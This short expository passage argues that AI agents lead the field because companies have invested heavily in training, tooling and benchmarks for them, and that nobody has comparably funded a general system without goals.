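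Companies have trained language models on long tasks, built software for agents to use, and written benchmarks that score agents on completing tasks. This work makes the next agent cheaper to build and easier to sell. Nobody has spent comparable sums on a general system without goals, so we don't know whether agents lead because they are the better design or because developers have worked on them more.
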